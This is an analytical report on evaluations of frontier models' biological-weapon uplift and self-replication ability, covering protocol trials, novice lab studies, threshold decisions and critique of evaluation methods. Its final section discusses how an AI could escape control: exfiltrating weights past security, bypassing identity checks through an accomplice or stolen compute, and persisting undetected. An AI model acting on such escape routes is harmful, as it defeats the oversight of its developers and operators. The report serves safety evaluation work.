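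The average number of failures is also a poor measure of how near a model is to success. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 would mean that a protocol had a 76% chance of passing each check and about a 1 in 136 chance of passing all of them. At Opus 4.6's average, the chance of passing all of them would be about 1 in 3,700. On these assumptions, Mythos Preview made a working protocol 27 times as likely, but someone who read a dozen protocols from each group would probably find none that worked. Even at Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8 failures, only 15% of protocols would pass every check.

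But there might be a bottleneck, with every protocol failing the same few checks, and then more attempts would not help. Anthropic did not publish which checks the protocols failed. All five of the agents' protocols had between three and five critical failures, which weakly suggests that they kept failing the same checks. If failures were independent and equally likely, five protocols would have such similar counts only about 8% of the time, but five runs are too few to settle the question.

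Another trial required more judgement. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts graded the plans and found none that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible plans. The graders noticed that the model would develop a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. This matters less for specialists, who bring it few such ideas.

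In the red teaming, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most in the fields they knew least. One of them pointed out that they would also be least likely to notice its mistakes in those fields.

### Novices in the laboratory

Someone with a perfect protocol still has to do the physical work, and Anthropic stressed that the procedure in its trial is hard for experts. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology procedure (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet.

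Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole procedure, compared with five (6.6%) of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five single tasks, most clearly at growing cells, which 69% of them managed compared with 55% of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant. Most people in both groups could grow the cells but hardly anyone could finish the procedure, so the gap between doing single steps and completing the whole task also appears when people do the work and a model only advises them.

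Only nine participants finished, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, and it had about 77. It later estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The participants also used the models of mid-2025, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. The result is a useful warning against assuming that high benchmark scores mean success in the laboratory, but it doesn't show how novices would do with the models of late 2026.

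### What newer models changed

Agents can fail at multi-step biological tasks even when no laboratory work is involved. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe two SecureBio benchmarks for agents. ABC-Bench tests whether agents can complete important parts of work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and agents did increasingly well on it. ABLE tests whether they can use specialised AI tools for designing proteins. They used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design process done entirely on a computer. Mueller and Donoughe add that nobody yet knows how performance on such benchmarks translates into real risk.

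In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, so it restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers make many of their decisions in this grey area, and proposes warning levels below CB-2 based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Applying those levels would require recording which step a model had made easier, which an average score doesn't show.

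Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September and scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long-form virology tasks. Its second score was lower than Mythos Preview's in April. Anthropic still described the model as modestly more capable than its immediate predecessors, so these tasks probably no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Anthropic did not report repeating the protocol trial for Mythos 5.1, and there is no newer count of critical failures to compare with the 4.3.

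Another automated test does require everything to work together. The model has to produce DNA designs that meet five criteria for each of ten targets. All the models compared got full marks on two of the criteria, but Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one target. The test's automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not function, and Anthropic plans to drop the test.

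The exercises with people gave mixed results. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group ran a defensive one, in which teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists, two of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in language models. On this problem, the model made up for most of the expertise the other three lacked. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

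It was less help to a group of Anthropic's science fellows who tried to design a harmful agent. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but graders found the plans only marginally feasible because the protocols and practical arrangements had large gaps. The fellows got through the early stages of the pathway but were weak in the later ones, much like the models tested on The Last Ones before April 2026.

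Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's failure to reach CB-2 mostly to poor judgement. The model gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. It stated guesses as figures, some of them wrong by a factor of ten or more, and overlooked how errors compound over a project with many steps. Users who knew how to question its advice tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. In effect, an expert gives the model the feedback that a network gives automatically, but a novice can't, so the same error rate does more damage to a novice's work.

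Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports several of the same weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which participants again had 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by that estimate the model made people about seven times as fast. Yet no report in the series had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

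A model can make a plan faster without making it more feasible, because speed and feasibility depend on different steps. Reading papers and running analyses used to take the most time, and a model can do both in minutes. The plan may still fail at a step that never took long, such as deciding which of two methods will work.

OpenAI's ratings also differ between biology and cybersecurity. The company first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, as a precaution. Its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity but announced no such rating for biology. OpenAI defines the ratings separately for each field, so the difference is only rough evidence that biology is further behind.

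### How much weight the judgements can bear

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depends on a small number of people. Three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, but one different rating could have changed either. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that, in the process for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on impressions, without saying what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that Anthropic could recognise a dangerous model in advance this way.

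Some automated tests also give the model a small budget. In a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies, the model analyses measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better ones. Human participants had two to three hours. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, while AISI allows a hundred times as many tokens for one attempt on a cyber range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, which would pay a skilled scientist for well under an hour. Even so, one of the eight runs by Mythos 5.1 beat the best of 57 human participants at predicting what a sequence would do. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the model's average score on this test could well understate its ability.

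The budget matters less to the CB-2 decision, which rested mainly on exercises with experts. Those exercises allowed only sixteen hours of writing, whereas a serious attempt at a weapon would last months, long enough to test parts of a plan, discover which ones failed and go back to the model. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version its experts used had somewhat worse judgement than the released model. Both limitations could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

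Anthropic also did not disclose any outside check of its biology decision before the release. It did arrange one for the same model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and had access to the model for ten business days. METR called its assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. That check was modest, but biology had less, and the evidence there is more subjective. Outside experts graded plans and ran exercises in biology, but they did not judge whether the evidence as a whole supported the conclusion.

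The case for relying on experts is that automated tests miss the errors that matter most. A grader can mark a design against a list of criteria, but the faults experts found in Mythos 5.1's work included citing a real paper for a finding it does not support and proposing a plan that needs more laboratory space than the user has. The model made these mistakes even though it did very well on the automated virology tests. With those tests alone, Anthropic would have had little reason to think that the model fell short.

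That argument supports using experts, but it is a poor reason to keep the trials small. Using more experts, running longer projects and publishing a list of which critical failures recur would address most of the criticism while keeping the judgement that only experts can provide. On the evidence published so far, it is reasonable for Anthropic to conclude that the models save experts a great deal of time but don't yet replace their knowledge.

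### Money, computing power and copies of the model

Nearly every step of self-replication happens on a computer and gives quick feedback, so progress on it should follow the cyber results more closely than the biological ones.

AISI's RepliBench splits the task into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (its parameters) from where the developer stores them, starting a working copy on new computers, and persisting there for a long time. Its 20 groups of tasks test pieces of these parts separately. Of the five models AISI tested for the April 2025 release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups, when a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

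Models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security. They had trouble with the identity checks that financial and cloud companies run on new customers, and with setting up a copy that would keep running reliably. They were already much more capable than the agents of 2023, which could not set up a Bitcoin wallet.

A best-of-ten score overstates how well a model would do when it has to complete several parts in sequence. If attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A model with that 6.7% rate on all four parts would complete them in a single pass about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could try each part ten times and recognise success, it would complete all four once in 16. Ten tries are realistic for renting a computer, where a failed attempt has little consequence,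 but an attempt to copy the weights may be the last if it sets off an alarm.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to more than 60% for the best models of 2025. AISI still considered an attempt at self-replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Those figures predate every model that has finished The Last Ones and probably understate what the leading models can now do.

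RepliBench tests its four parts separately, so none of its scores measures how often a model completes the whole task. In a December 2024 study at Fudan University, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, two open-weight models produced live, separate copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had given the models access to their own weights and to a machine that could run them. The models did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or get past a developer's security, so this study did not test the whole chain either. A realistic test would be hard to justify, because the model would have to take real money from real people and then run on computers that the evaluators do not control. Simulated banks and cloud companies would avoid that, but they would leave out whatever makes the real ones difficult.

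The identity check looks like a bottleneck, but it could be avoided in two ways. A human accomplice could pass it once and hand over the account, or the model could steal computing power instead of renting it. Judging by the Zero Energy results, theft may now be easier for some models than opening an account. The stolen machines would still have to be powerful enough to run a large model, which most office computers are not, and their owners might notice the load.

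Self-replication also differs from the other chains because each success makes further attempts possible. Suppose each of the four parts works 80% of the time, so an attempt to make a copy succeeds 41% of the time. If every copy makes three attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves an average of 1.2 successors, and the number of copies tends to grow, although a line starting from one copy would still die out about half the time. If every copy makes only two attempts, it leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and every line eventually dies out.

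A model with a completion rate well below one half could therefore spread or fail to spread, depending on how long each copy survives. Survival is the slow part of this pathway, so a one-day test can show that a copy is running, but not whether it could pay its bills for three months while a cloud company's fraud team looked for it.
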